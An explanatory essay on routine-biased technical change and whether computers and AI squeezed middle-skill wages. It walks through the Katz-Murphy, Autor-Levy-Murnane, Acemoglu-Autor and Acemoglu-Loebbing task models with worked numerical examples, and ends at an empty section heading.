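# Routine-biased technical change and middle-skill wages: the evidence for non-monotonic returns to skill

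## Skill, pay and routine work: what the claim says

Routine-biased technical change is technical change that replaces labour in routine tasks. In this literature, a routine task is one that follows rules explicit enough to program, whether the work is clerical (keeping accounts, sorting records) or manual (repeating one precise operation on an assembly line). Labour economists took up the idea in the early 2000s to explain why rich countries were gaining jobs at the top and bottom of the pay scale and losing them in between. Many then applied the idea to pay, reasoning that if computers took over the work of middle-skill workers, those workers' pay should have fallen behind that of both more-skilled and less-skilled workers.

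The claim is about how the return to skill, which is how much more a worker earns for having more skill, has changed over time. A quantity is monotonic in skill if it only rises or only falls as skill increases, and non-monotonic if it changes direction. According to the routine-work account, wages grew more slowly in the middle of the skill range than at the bottom or the top.

### From skill bias to routine bias

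In the earlier account, the relationship between skill and pay never changed direction. In 1974 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen asked why the pay of Dutch workers with post-school education had risen for decades even though their numbers had grown enormously. He described a race between technology, which keeps raising the demand for educated workers, and schools, which keep raising the supply, with the pay gap depending on which is ahead. Economists came to call the demand side of this race skill-biased technical change, meaning technical change that raises demand for more educated workers relative to less educated ones.

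Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, turned the race into something one could estimate. Their model has two kinds of labour, college and high-school, and one equation:

log (college wage ÷ high-school wage) = (1/σ) × [D − log (college supply ÷ high-school supply)]

D is the relative demand for graduates. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily employers swap one kind of worker for the other, and the higher it is, the less a glut of graduates pulls down their pay. Katz and Murphy let D grow along a straight line and put σ at about 1.41. On that estimate a 10 per cent rise in the relative supply of graduates lowers their relative wage by about 7 per cent, while the demand trend pushes it up by about 3.3 per cent a year. Relative supply grew by some 4.5 per cent a year over the period, which was enough to cancel nearly all of the push. In the 1970s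 supply grew faster than that and the college premium fell. In the 1980s supply slowed and the premium shot up. (A skill premium is the ratio of the wage at one skill level to the wage at a lower one; the college premium is the one economists quote most.)

Over the whole period, the pay gaps between education groups widened as the theory suggests. Real weekly pay rose by about 11 per cent for American workers with eight to eleven years of schooling, 14.1 per cent for those with twelve, 14.4 per cent for those with some college and 23 per cent for graduates. The pattern was less regular over shorter periods. Between 1963 and 1971 the same four groups gained 17.1, 16.7, 16.4 and 25.5 per cent, which is technically a U-shape. The dip is far too shallow to support any conclusion, and it came before computers were common in offices, but it shows how easily a pattern of this kind can appear.

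Katz and Murphy inferred a shift in demand toward college graduates from the fact that they became both more numerous and better paid. They found that most of the shift had happened inside detailed industries and occupations, and judged that new technology was the likely reason, though nobody had measured it. Their model treats a worker with some college as 0.69 of a high-school graduate plus 0.29 of a college graduate, so within the model that worker's pay can only grow at a rate between the other two. The model therefore could not show middle-skill pay growing more slowly than both, even if the wage data did.

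Later economists gave more weight to a different problem, which is that some workers' real pay fell. In the simplest version of the race, technology makes some workers more productive than others but leaves nobody worse off. *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (Autor, 2022) reports that between 1979 and 2017 the real earnings of American men in full-time work fell by 10 per cent for those with some college, 21 per cent for high-school graduates and 25 per cent for those who had not finished high school. People with a high-school education or less were also becoming scarcer, which should have raised their pay. They supplied over 75 per cent of working hours in 1963 and under 40 per cent in 2017. Autor allows that weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage and foreign trade may all have contributed, but argues that some of the fall came from technology that takes tasks away from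 people, which the simple race leaves out.

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers replace workers in cognitive and manual tasks that follow explicit rules, and make workers more productive in non-routine problem-solving and complex communication. Their approach shifted the unit of analysis from workers' schooling to the tasks they do on the job.

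Goos and Manning (2004), in *Lousy and Lovely Jobs*, saw that the two accounts make different predictions about the lowest-paid jobs. If technology favours skill as such, employment should grow faster the better a job pays. If it replaces routine work, employment should shrink in the middle rather than at the bottom, because the worst-paid jobs are mostly not routine. British data for 1975 to 1999 matched the second prediction. The employment share of middle-wage occupations fell while the shares of low-wage and high-wage occupations rose, a pattern they called job polarisation. Goos and Manning (2007), in the published *Lousy and lovely jobs*, described the record as "not entirely consistent" with skill bias. By the time of Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014), in *Explaining job polarization*, which covers 16 Western European countries, the second account was known as routine-biased technological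 change.

Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, argues that the older account still explains most of the long-run movement in American pay gaps up to about 2015. Since then the college premium has been flat and lower than the model predicts. Katz would keep the framework but amend it, partly to distinguish conventional computing, which automates routine tasks, from AI, which can learn and so may automate non-routine ones.

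### The argument, step by step

Written out, the case for a squeezed middle has four steps, and people who use it to forecast add a fifth.

1. Computers do routine tasks, and do them ever more cheaply.
2. Workers in the middle of the skill range were the ones doing those tasks.
3. Demand for labour therefore moved away from the middle of the job ladder and towards both ends.
4. Pay in the middle therefore fell relative to pay at the bottom and at the top.
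5. Automation still to come, AI included, will do the same again.

Hardly anyone disputes that computers made routine work cheap. The cost of computation fell at double-digit annual rates for decades. Autor points out that no employer today would pay a person to add up columns of numbers, which used to be a full-time job.

Goos and Manning used American data to check whether middle-skill workers did the routine tasks. They matched official ratings of what each occupation requires to 1983 wages, and split workers into three equal groups by the pay of their occupation. In the middle third, 63 per cent of workers were in jobs that needed above-average routine cognitive skill and 58 per cent in jobs that needed above-average routine manual skill. Both shares were higher than in the other two thirds. The share of workers in jobs that needed above-average non-routine cognitive skill rose steeply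 with pay, from 17 per cent in the lowest third to 88 per cent in the highest. Non-routine manual work was most common in the lowest third. The claim that middle-skill workers did the routine tasks therefore holds as a tendency, but on either measure taken singly, about two in five workers in the middle third had jobs that were not especially routine.

It is less obvious why low-paid work would be hard to automate. Autor gives the example of a hotel cleaner who finds a drinks can and a perfume bottle on the floor of a guest's room, and knows that the can is rubbish and that the bottle has fallen off a table. Most adults could make that judgement, but it relies on tacit knowledge that almost nobody could write down as rules. *Automation and Polarization* (Acemoglu and Loebbing, 2026) adds that the lowest-paid workers earn so little that replacing them saves an employer less than replacing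 workers in the middle. The two explanations are compatible, but they differ on what would lead to automation. Good enough software would remove the obstacle of tacit knowledge, while cheap enough machines or a high enough minimum wage would remove the obstacle of low pay.

The shift in demand favors high-paid workers more than low-paid ones. Computers raise the output of people such as doctors, architects and analysts, because their work relies on information and calculation, which have become cheap. Autor says computers mostly neither replace low-paid service workers nor help them much. If these workers' relative pay improves, it is mainly because other workers' pay has worsened.

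The step from jobs to pay is the weakest part of the argument. It is meant to show wage polarisation, which is slower wage growth in the middle of the wage distribution than at both ends. Economists usually track this with the 90/50 ratio (the wage at the 90th percentile over the median), which rises under polarisation, and the 50/10 ratio (the median over the wage at the 10th percentile), which falls. But law, medicine and engineering require degrees and licences, so clerks who lose routine jobs are more likely to move into service jobs, where their arrival pushes down pay even though the technology had spared those jobs. Wages in the middle may then fall behind those at the bottom, or both may fall together. Autor therefore calls the effect on wage growth "formally ambiguous", but treats the U-shape in employment as a firm prediction.

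Early evidence from Britain suggested that the ambiguity mattered in practice. Goos and Manning found that pay in the worst jobs fell relative to pay in middling jobs during the same decades that the worst jobs grew in number, and they acknowledged that this was a problem for the theory. Rising relative demand for low-paid work should have raised its relative wage.

The forecast does not follow from the other steps, even if all of them are true. Acemoglu and Loebbing distinguish interior automation, in which machines take tasks of intermediate complexity and leave the simplest and the most complex to people, from low-skill automation, in which machines take every task below some level of complexity. Only interior automation lowers middle-skill pay relative to pay at both ends, and in their model it eventually gives way to low-skill automation as capital gets cheaper. The definition of routine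 work also describes only what a machine can do when a programmer has to spell out each step, so it does not limit what a system that learns from examples can do.

### Four things "non-monotonic returns" can mean

Part of the disagreement about all this is verbal. Someone who speaks of non-monotonic returns to skill may mean any of the following.

- A wage valley, in which the level of pay actually falls over some stretch as skill rises, so that a middle-skill worker earns less than a low-skill one.
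- A non-monotonic change in returns, in which wage growth falls and then rises as one moves up the skill range, while higher skill may still earn more throughout.
- A skill premium that shrinks below some point in the range and grows above it.
- A qualification that does not repay its cost to the person who takes it.

A hypothetical economy with five skill levels helps distinguish them. The figures are hourly wages before and after a wave of automation.

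| Skill level | Wage before | Wage after | Growth | Premium over the level below, before | Premium over the level below, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 | 11.5 | 15% | – | – |
| Second | 14 | 14.7 | 5% | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| Middle | 20 | 20 | 0% | 1.43 | 1.36 |
| Fourth | 30 | 32.4 | 8% | 1.50 | 1.62 |
| Highest | 50 | 57.5 | 15% | 1.67 | 1.77 |

Wage growth in this economy is strongly U-shaped across skill levels. The ratio of the middle wage to the bottom wage falls from 2.0 to 1.74, while the ratio of the top wage to the middle wage rises from 2.5 to 2.88. Wages still rise with every step up in skill, and the smallest rise, from the lowest level to the second, is 28 per cent. A school-leaver who decided not to acquire middle skills after hearing that "the returns to middle skills have collapsed" would give up a large increase in pay. The ratio of the top wage to the bottom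 wage stays at five to one, so a comparison of only those two levels would miss the change.

In this table, the U-shape in wage growth and the split in the premium are equivalent. The premium at each step is a ratio of two wages, so it widens when the higher wage grows faster than the lower one and shrinks when it grows more slowly. If wage growth falls with skill up to the middle and rises after it, the premium must shrink below the middle and widen above it. This equivalence depends on comparing the same skill levels before and after. Studies of wage polarisation generally compare percentiles instead, and the people at the 50th percentile in 2010 may be quite unlike those who were there in 1980. Acemoglu and Loebbing state their theoretical result in terms of premiums between fixed types of worker, so data on percentiles can agree with it without confirming it.

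Whether a qualification pays also depends on fees, earnings given up while studying and how long the person will go on working. Suppose that moving from the second level to the middle takes a two-year course with fees of 20,000, and that a working year has 2,000 hours. Before the change, the course costs 76,000, including lost pay, and raises earnings by 12,000 a year. Afterwards, it costs 78,800 and raises earnings by 10,600. Ignoring tax and interest, the time needed to recover the cost rises from a little over six years to about seven and a half. The course is still well worth taking for a 25-year-old. For somebody with seven working years left after the course, it goes from a small gain to a small loss, even though the middle level earns a third more than the level below it.

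Popular writers sometimes conflate these meanings by describing a barbell, with high rewards for basic and advanced skill and low rewards for intermediate skill. That image best fits a wage valley, whereas the routine-work argument is about growth.

### Why a wage valley is hard to sustain

If the percentage changes in the table repeat, the lowest skill level earns 15.2 and the second level 16.2 after three rounds. After a fourth round they earn 17.5 and 17.0, so the less skilled worker earns more.

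If lowest-level work paid more than second-level work, some second-level workers would switch to it, since they can do both. This would increase the supply of labour at the lowest level and reduce it at the second, pushing the two wages together until they were equal. More generally, if workers can do every job that requires less skill than they have, pay at any skill level cannot stay below pay at a lower one. Technology can then at most flatten the pay schedule, so that over some range extra skill earns no extra pay.

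In practice, workers start leaving middle-skill jobs well before wages there fall below those in low-skill jobs, because those who were only slightly better off in the middle leave as soon as that advantage disappears. The easier it is to move down, the more the wage losses spread to low-skill jobs, and the weaker the U-shape in wage growth becomes. If easy movement rules out a valley in wage levels, it should also reduce wage polarisation.

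The reasoning assumes that skill can be ranked on a single scale, as in Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, where each worker's skill is a number between 0 and 1. Real skills are more varied. Twenty years of keeping ledgers doesn't make a book-keeper good at lifting patients, and a care assistant with less schooling may be better at it. If the book-keeping work disappears, the book-keeper can take a care job only as a beginner, and can end up earning less than people who would rank lower on any general scale of skill.

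Some skills are useful to only one employer. Katz and Murphy point to this, together with rules that lay off the newest workers first, to explain why less experienced men lost more when demand for less educated men weakened in the 1980s. Among American men with twelve years of schooling, real weekly pay fell about 20 per cent between 1979 and 1987 for those in their first five years of work, and about 3 per cent for those with 26 to 35 years of experience. Specialised knowledge protects workers while their jobs last, but those who lose their jobs take a large pay cut because most of that knowledge has no value to other employers.

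A valley is also possible if barriers keep more skilled workers out of less skilled jobs, for example because those jobs are in another region or can be obtained only through a closed network. The degrees and licences that keep a clerk out of the law do not have this effect, because they block movement into more skilled work, while the argument against a valley requires only movement into less skilled work. A less skilled job may also pay more because it is dangerous or done at night, in which case more skilled workers could take it but would rather not.

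Some jobs also pay more than the same worker could earn elsewhere, and employers do not have to offer them to everyone who wants one. A machine operator in such a job can earn more for years than a better-qualified person outside it. Firms may be especially likely to automate these jobs because replacing the workers in them saves the most money. MIT's *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*, reporting research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, attributes 52 per cent of the growth in American income inequality between 1980 and 2016 to automation, including about 10 percentage points from replacing workers who had earned such a premium. When these workers lose their jobs, pay in the middle of the distribution falls, even if the market's reward for skill has not changed.

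### Skill by wage, schooling, occupation or test

The argument depends on who counts as a middle-skill worker. Researchers do not observe skill directly, so they use one of four proxies, and the choice of proxy can determine their conclusion.

The most common measure of skill is wage rank. Goos and Manning order jobs by their median wage at the start of the period and treat the order as a scale of skill. This is convenient and covers everybody, but it makes pay rise with skill by definition, so no data could show middle-skill jobs paying less than low-skill ones. A study that ranks people by wage can therefore measure only changes over time.

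Education avoids that circularity, since people mostly finish it before they start earning, but it is a coarse measure of skill. Katz and Murphy note that sex, schooling and experience together account for only about a third of the differences in pay between workers, so most of what employers reward varies among workers with the same education.

Occupation is closest to the theory, which is about tasks, but it has a problem of its own. An occupation's average wage depends on both who works in it and the task price, which is what the market pays for a fixed amount of one kind of work, whoever does it. If computers replace the weakest clerks and the best remain, the average clerk's wage can rise while the price of clerical work falls. A change in the average caused by a change in who works there is a composition effect. This effect can also lower the average. If capable people leave a declining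 occupation early, its average wage falls by more than the task price.

Test scores in reading or arithmetic measure something closer to ability, independently of pay and job. But they reveal little about dexterity, patience or a knack for calming angry customers, which make up most of the skill in many service jobs.

The choice of scale matters because these scales rank people differently. A graduate who stacks shelves, for example, is high-skill by education but low-skill by occupation. Goos and Manning found that British workers had become much better educated even in the worst jobs. Those jobs may have come to need more schooling, or a shortage of good jobs may have forced some educated workers to take bad ones.

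Whether the middle appears to have lost ground depends on whether workers are ranked by schooling or by pay. Among American men between 1979 and 2017, each step up in education went with better earnings growth. Earnings fell for men without a four-year degree, rose 12 per cent for men with one and rose 43 per cent for men with a postgraduate degree. Yet middle-wage occupations shrank throughout the period. Autor's explanation is that the workers who left those occupations for low-paid services mostly had no degree, while graduates stayed in professional and managerial work. A factory worker with a high-school diploma and a decent wage in 1980 was near the middle of the pay ranking but well down the education ranking. When that worker's pay fell, the loss contributed to a U-shape in the ranking by pay and to a steadily widening gap in the ranking by education.

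## The task model: why computers replaced middle-skill work

To work out which tasks computers could take over, Autor and colleagues started from the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following holes punched in cards. The loom could weave even a silk portrait that took more than 10,000 cards, because a person had specified every step in advance. Autor and colleagues argued that modern computers were still this type of machine, but vastly faster and cheaper. Earlier generations of advanced machinery had created extra paperwork for clerks, but computers could also process information, so they could handle that paperwork themselves.

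This reasoning gave four groups of tasks, each with its own prediction.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, bank-teller work: computers replace workers | Diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing people: computers make workers more productive |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace workers | Cleaning, truck driving: little effect either way |

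Whether a task counts as "routine" here has little to do with how boring or easy it is. Cleaning offices is monotonous but counts as non-routine, and long multiplication counts as routine even though most people find it hard.

### Why both ends resisted programming

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote, "We can know more than we can tell." In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) used this remark to explain which jobs computers had not replaced. Payroll and alphabetical filing were easy to program because clerks already followed written procedures that a program could copy. Nobody has such a procedure for cracking an egg on the rim of a bowl, recognising a bird from a glimpse or writing a persuasive paragraph.

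These tasks have little in common except that people cannot say how they do them. Autor argues that arithmetic and formal logic are easier to program because people invented them and wrote down the rules. Sight, balance, speech and common sense evolved, so an engineer must first work out what people do without thinking. A book-keeper's calculations were therefore easier to automate than a cleaner's ability to see, even though employers pay book-keepers more than cleaners.

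That mismatch makes a squeezed middle possible. If tasks were hard for machines in the same order as for people, automation would start with the least skilled work and move up. Autor instead places the tasks that are hard to automate in two groups of jobs. Professional and managerial work depends on intuition, persuasion and solving unfamiliar problems. Cooking, cleaning, care and security work depend on adapting to the surroundings and dealing with people in person. The paradox explains why both groups were hard to program, but showing that the jobs between them were easy to program requires evidence about what those workers did.

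### Measuring routine work

No long-running American survey asked workers how routine their jobs were. Autor and colleagues turned to the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a handbook that the US Department of Labor first published in 1939 to help employment offices place job-seekers. Its examiners observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 characteristics. Autor and colleagues picked five of these as stand-ins for the kinds of task in their theory:

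- mathematical reasoning, for non-routine analytic work;
- responsibility for directing and planning, for non-routine interactive work;
- the need to meet precise limits or standards, for routine cognitive work;
- finger dexterity, for routine manual work;
- coordination of eye, hand and foot, for non-routine manual work.

None of the five ratings measures whether a task can be programmed. Workers who attach hands to watch faces need finger dexterity, but so do dentists. The rating for eye-hand-foot coordination applies to bus drivers, cattle hands, pilots and gymnasts. When Autor and colleagues replaced each rating with a blend of several similar ones, the link between computers and declining routine cognitive work was statistically significant only for the 1990s, and they acknowledged that the choice of measure matters. The handbook also gave service jobs little coverage, which is a particular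 drawback for studying the lowest-paid work.

Since the ratings have no natural unit, the study converted them into ranks, with the 1960 average set at 50 on each measure. Between 1970 and 1998, as employment shifted between occupations, the average fell by 8.7 points for routine cognitive work and 4.3 for routine manual work, while it rose by 6.8 points for analytic work and 11.5 for interactive work. Both routine measures had risen in the 1960s.

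Non-routine manual work fell by 4.9 points over the same period, slightly more than routine manual work. Autor and colleagues treat this as neutral because their theory makes no prediction about such work. The decline is harder to reconcile with the expectation that non-routine jobs at the bottom will grow. But it almost stopped in the 1990s, and the measure is a poor count of cleaners and carers because it also includes jobs such as cattle hands.

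The evidence that computers caused the fall in routine work comes mainly from comparing 140 industries. Industries with 10 percentage points more routine work in 1960 had a rate of computer use about 13 points higher in 1997. In the 1990s, each extra 10 percentage points of growth in computer use per decade went with an extra fall of 1.8 points in routine cognitive work and 2.5 points in routine manual work. On the same estimates, routine cognitive work would hardly have fallen in an industry with no growth in computer use.

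Two checks make a causal reading more plausible. Industries that later computerised quickly had not been shedding routine work significantly faster in the 1960s, and general investment in plant and equipment explained little of the change once Autor and colleagues controlled for computers. Still, computer use accounted for only 7 to 12 per cent of the variation between industries in how fast routine work declined in the 1990s. Autor and colleagues also regard buying computers and reorganising work as decisions that firms make together, so the estimates do not isolate the effect of one on the other.

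The tasks within occupations changed as well. In 1976 the Department of Labor described secretaries as people who type, take shorthand and deal with callers. By 2000 its description included training new staff and doing research on the internet. Autor and colleagues compared the 1977 and 1991 editions of the handbook and found that routine cognitive content fell most in the occupations that took up computers fastest. They found no such relationship for routine manual content. The evidence that computers replaced routine work is therefore stronger for offices than for factories.

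The study's best-known estimate is that this process explains 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998, but that figure is fragile. In a 2001 draft, Autor and colleagues put the share at 30 to 40 per cent. In the published calculations, the movement between occupations that the study attributes to computers explains 20 to 25 per cent of the growth over the whole period. The share reaches 60 per cent or more only for 1980 to 1998, and only when the calculation includes changes within occupations.

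### From tasks to three wages

A theory of demand for graduates is not yet a theory of the middle. The model in the 2003 study has only two kinds of task:

output = (routine labour + computers)^(1−β) × (non-routine labour)^β

Here β is the share of spending that goes to non-routine work. Computers and routine workers are interchangeable, so no employer will pay more for a unit of routine work than it costs to have a computer do it. As computers get cheaper, routine pay per unit falls at the same rate, and workers who are nearly as good at non-routine tasks switch to them. The people with the greatest advantage in non-routine work benefit, and Autor and colleagues take them to be mostly graduates. The model provides a cause for skill-biased technical change, but it could not produce a U-shape because it includes no cleaning or care work.

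Daron Acemoglu and David Autor added a third group in 2011, in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*. Their model has fixed numbers of low-, middle- and high-skill workers, L, M and H, and tasks ordered from 0, the simplest, to 1, the most complex. Any group can do any task, but as tasks get more complex, the advantage of middle-skill workers over low-skill ones grows, as does that of high-skill workers over middle-skill ones. Employers give each task to whichever group does it most cheaply. Low-skill workers therefore do the tasks below a point *a*, high-skill workers do those above a point *b*, and middle-skill workers do those in between.

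In the simplest version, buyers spend the same amount on every task. If low-skill workers do a fifth of the tasks, they receive a fifth of all spending and divide it among themselves. With total output Y, the three wages are:

low wage = *a* × Y ÷ L

middle wage = (*b* − *a*) × Y ÷ M

high wage = (1 − *b*) × Y ÷ H

Suppose the low-, middle- and high-skill groups do 20%, 40% and 40% of the tasks and make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the workforce. Their wages are then 0.5, 1 and 2 times output per worker, so pay doubles with each step up in skill.

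If machines take over a quarter of the middle tasks while both boundaries stay fixed, the middle group's share of tasks drops from 0.4 to 0.3, and its wage falls to 0.75 times output per worker. The middle-to-low wage ratio falls from 2 to 1.5 and the high-to-middle ratio rises from 2 to 2.67, while high-skill workers still earn four times as much as low-skill workers. The change in returns to skill is therefore non-monotonic, even though middle-skill workers still earn more than low-skill workers.

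Output grows, so low and high pay rise in absolute terms. Middle pay stays at its original level only if output grows by a third, which in this example requires machines to do the automated tasks for less than about a fifth of what people used to cost. That is conceivable for some tasks, given how cheap computing has become, so the model predicts that middle pay falls relative to low and high pay, but not necessarily in absolute terms.

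In reality, the boundaries would move. Middle-skill workers are now a quarter cheaper relative to the other two groups, so employers would give them some of the tasks those groups used to do. The table shows that the outcome depends heavily on which group loses tasks. In the third row, middle-skill workers take a tenth of the low-skill group's tasks, and in the fourth, they take a tenth of the high-skill group's. The last row assumes that middle-skill workers are exactly twice as productive as low-skill workers at every task near the lower boundary, so nothing slows their move into low-skill tasks.

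| | Low wage | Middle wage | High wage | Middle-to-low | High-to-middle | High-to-low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Boundaries fixed | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.67 | 4.00 |
| Some move down | 0.45 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 2.50 | 4.44 |
| Some move up | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.80 | 1.70 | 2.12 | 3.60 |
| Unhindered move down | 0.42 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 4.80 |

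The U-shape disappears in the last row. The low and middle groups share the loss equally, the middle-to-low ratio is back at 2, and only the gap between high-skill workers and everyone else has widened. The wage data would show no polarisation, although machines replaced workers only in middle-skill tasks.

Which group suffers more depends on how quickly relative productivity changes near each boundary. Let *s* be the proportional rate at which middle-skill workers' advantage over low-skill workers grows with complexity around *a*, and *t* the rate at which high-skill workers' advantage over middle-skill workers grows around *b*. After a small amount of automation, low-skill pay falls relative to high-skill pay if

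*s* × *a* < *t* × (1 − *b*)

If *s* is small, middle-skill workers keep most of their advantage when they take simpler work, so they displace many low-skill workers. If *t* is large, they quickly struggle as work becomes more complex, which protects high-skill workers. The effect also depends on each group's initial share of tasks. In the example, low-skill workers start with a share of 0.2 (*a*) and high-skill workers with 0.4 (1 − *b*). Even if *s* and *t* are equal, low-skill workers fare worse because the same number of lost tasks is a larger fraction of their initial share.

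Licences and degree requirements also protect high-skill workers from competition, but not all middle-skill workers moved into lower-skill jobs. Autor and colleagues found that, between 1980 and 1998, high-school graduates shifted within industries towards jobs with more directing and planning (up 3.7 points a decade) and less mathematics (down 1.5 points). Some of them seem to have taken on part of managers' work.

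The model's most convenient assumption, that spending is equal on every task, is doubtful. Autor points out that people spent a larger share of their income on medicine as it became more effective, but a smaller share on food as it became cheaper. If demand for the professions grows as it did for medicine, high-skill pay rises by more than the table shows.

The model also applies to tasks moved abroad. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, considers how tasks are divided between domestic and foreign workers as well as between people and machines. In the model, moving a quarter of the middle tasks to an office abroad would change relative wages at home in the same way as automating them. A fall in middle pay would therefore fit the model without showing that computers caused it.

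### Routine work outside the middle

Acemoglu and Autor assume that machines replace mid-skill tasks, but many routine tasks were not in the middle of the skill range. The handbook's examples of work that needs finger dexterity include packing vegetables, sewing fasteners onto clothes and feeding wire into a machine that makes light bulbs. Autor and colleagues count cashiers and telephone operators among the workers whose tasks computers took over. These jobs were seldom well paid, and routine workers were spread across much of the lower half of the wage range. Some work nearer the middle was not routine. Construction workers, Autor's example, supply judgement that no machine could replace, and they produce far more with an excavator than with a shovel.

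Because the link is loose, the model's conclusion can change. If machines remove the same tenth of all tasks in the same economy, but take half from the low-skill group and half from the middle, then with fixed boundaries low-, middle- and high-skill wages become 0.375, 0.875 and 2 times output per worker. The middle-to-low ratio rises from 2 to 2.33 and the high-to-middle ratio from 2 to 2.29, so returns rise at every step, as in the older account of skill bias. The middle loses ground to the bottom only if it loses a larger fraction of its tasks, which in this example requires more than two-thirds of the automated tasks to come from the middle.

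The evidence for the link is stronger when workers are ranked by education. Autor and colleagues repeated their industry comparison for 1980 to 1998 within four education groups. The figures below are the extra change per decade, in points, that went with an extra 10 percentage points of growth in computer use.

| Education | Routine cognitive work | Routine manual work |
|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | −0.3 | −0.9 |
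| High-school diploma | −2.8 | −2.6 |
| Some college | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| Four-year degree | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The effect is concentrated in the two middle groups, as the argument requires. However, the estimates for workers without a diploma are too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for workers with some college. Autor and colleagues suggest that workers without a diploma may have lacked the skills to move to other tasks. If so, the estimates for them are small because they stayed in routine work, and we can infer little from those estimates about what happened to their pay.

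### What "routine" still marks

In 2003, non-routine tasks included driving through city traffic, reading the handwriting on a cheque, diagnosing illness and drafting legal documents. Machines can now do at least part of each. Autor and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that such tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerisation. They also noted that engineers were developing neural networks, although these had so far played little part in the spread of computers. By 2014 Autor was describing machine learning as a way around Polanyi's paradox, because a system can use examples to infer the rules that people follow without knowing them.

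It is better to keep the original meaning of "routine", a task that follows explicit rules, than to call a task routine once a machine can do it. The latter would make the first premise true by definition and useless for predicting which tasks machines will take over. The original meaning now covers a smaller share of the tasks machines can do. Tasks with explicit rules are still good candidates for automation, but tasks without them may now be automated too.

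Even under the original meaning, whether a task is routine depends partly on the employer. Autor and colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon's 1960 observation that a machine needs less flexibility if people control its surroundings. Cash machines could not verify a signature or make conversation, but they replaced much of what bank tellers did because banks reorganised the transaction around what the machine could do. Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought*, a commentary on Autor's later work, adds that many employers have broken up and simplified jobs to make them easier to outsource or automate. A rating from a 1977 handbook records how firms organised a job at the time, and firms could change how they organised it.

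Equitable Growth also reports that Autor doubts that existing models can capture the effects of AI. The three-group model can still be used to calculate how wages change once someone specifies which tasks machines take over. But placing those tasks in the middle was based on the limits of hand-written programs. A machine that drafts contracts takes over tasks above *b*, and one that cleans hotel rooms takes over tasks below *a*.

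## When machines take the middle and when they take the bottom

In Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, unlike in the three-group model, employers choose which tasks machines do, and they use a machine wherever it costs less than a person. Machines may therefore do tasks in the middle of the range, at the bottom or at the top, and the effect on wages depends on which tasks they do.

In this model, each worker has a skill level *s* and each task has a complexity *x*, both between 0 and 1. Any worker can do any task, and so can capital (machines, robots and software), though often very badly. A worker of skill *s* earns w(*s*) and completes ψ(*s*, *x*) units of task *x*. A unit of capital completes ψ(*k*, *x*) units and costs 1/*q*, so a higher *q* means cheaper machines.

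The model has two main assumptions. First, the productivity advantage of more skilled workers grows with task complexity, so employers give them the more complex tasks. Second, capital's productivity relative to any one type of worker has a single peak along the range of tasks, possibly at one end. This ensures that the automated tasks form one unbroken range, but it doesn't determine where that range lies.

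### Why machines skip the simplest tasks

Machines stay out of the simplest task as long as

w(0) ÷ ψ(0, 0) < (1/*q*) ÷ ψ(*k*, 0)

The left side is the cost of getting one unit of the task from the least skilled worker, and the right side is the cost of getting it from a machine. A corresponding condition applies to the most skilled worker and the most complex task. In the following invented example, a machine costs 12 an hour.

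| | Simplest task | Middle task |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage of the worker who does it | 10 | 20 |
| Worker's output per hour | 5 | 4 |
| Labour cost per unit | 2 | 5 |
| Machine's output per hour | 4 | 3 |
| Machine cost per unit | 3 | 4 |

An employer would buy the machine for the middle task and keep the worker for the simplest one, even though the machine produces three-quarters as much as the worker in the middle task and four-fifths as much in the simplest. The worker in the middle task costs twice as much, so replacing that worker saves enough to pay for the machine.

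Autor's explanation, that simple manual work is hard to program, concerns a different row of the table. If the simplest task were cleaning and the machine completed only one unit an hour, each unit would cost 12. In symbols, Autor's explanation is a low ψ(*k*, 0), and the cost explanation is a low w(0). Either can satisfy the inequality, but the worker is more secure under Autor's. With the figures in the table, the machine takes the simplest task if its cost drops below 8 an hour or a minimum wage rises above 15. If it completed only one unit an hour, its cost would have to drop below 2 or the minimum wage rise above 60.

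Acemoglu and Loebbing prove that low pay at the bottom is not enough to produce interior automation. A machine's productivity relative to the least skilled worker must also rise as tasks get slightly harder than the simplest one. Suppose that worker could produce 1.5 units an hour of the middle task. The machine would then produce 0.8 times as much as the worker in the simplest task and twice as much in the middle one, which meets the requirement. If the machine's relative advantage were instead greatest in the simplest task, automation would begin at the bottom, however little people there earned.

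There is decent evidence that employers automate more when low-paid labour becomes more expensive. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, compared similar American manufacturers on either side of state borders and found that a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage increased robot adoption by roughly 8 per cent of its average rate. According to Fortune (2026), German plants with many workers doing simple, routine manual tasks were the most likely to adopt robots when the country introduced a minimum wage in 2015. Aaronson and Phelan (2020), in *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, also used American minimum-wage rises and found that technology had been replacing a broader set of low-wage routine jobs since the financial crisis. Acemoglu and Loebbing give an example from farming, where growers turned to machines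 after the United States ended the Bracero programme and shut out about half a million Mexican farmworkers.

These findings show that labour costs matter for jobs that machines could already nearly do. But much of the work studied was routine, and so would also be vulnerable on Autor's account. The findings therefore do not establish that low pay protected cleaners and carers after 1980.

A higher minimum wage can also discourage automation. Downey (2015), in *Partial Automation*, argues that technology often automates only the difficult part of a task and leaves an easier job for a lower-paid worker. A till that does the arithmetic, for example, still needs a cashier. If the minimum wage raises that worker's pay, the technology becomes less profitable. This effect cannot occur in Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, where workers and machines are substitutes.

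### Where automation goes as machines get cheaper

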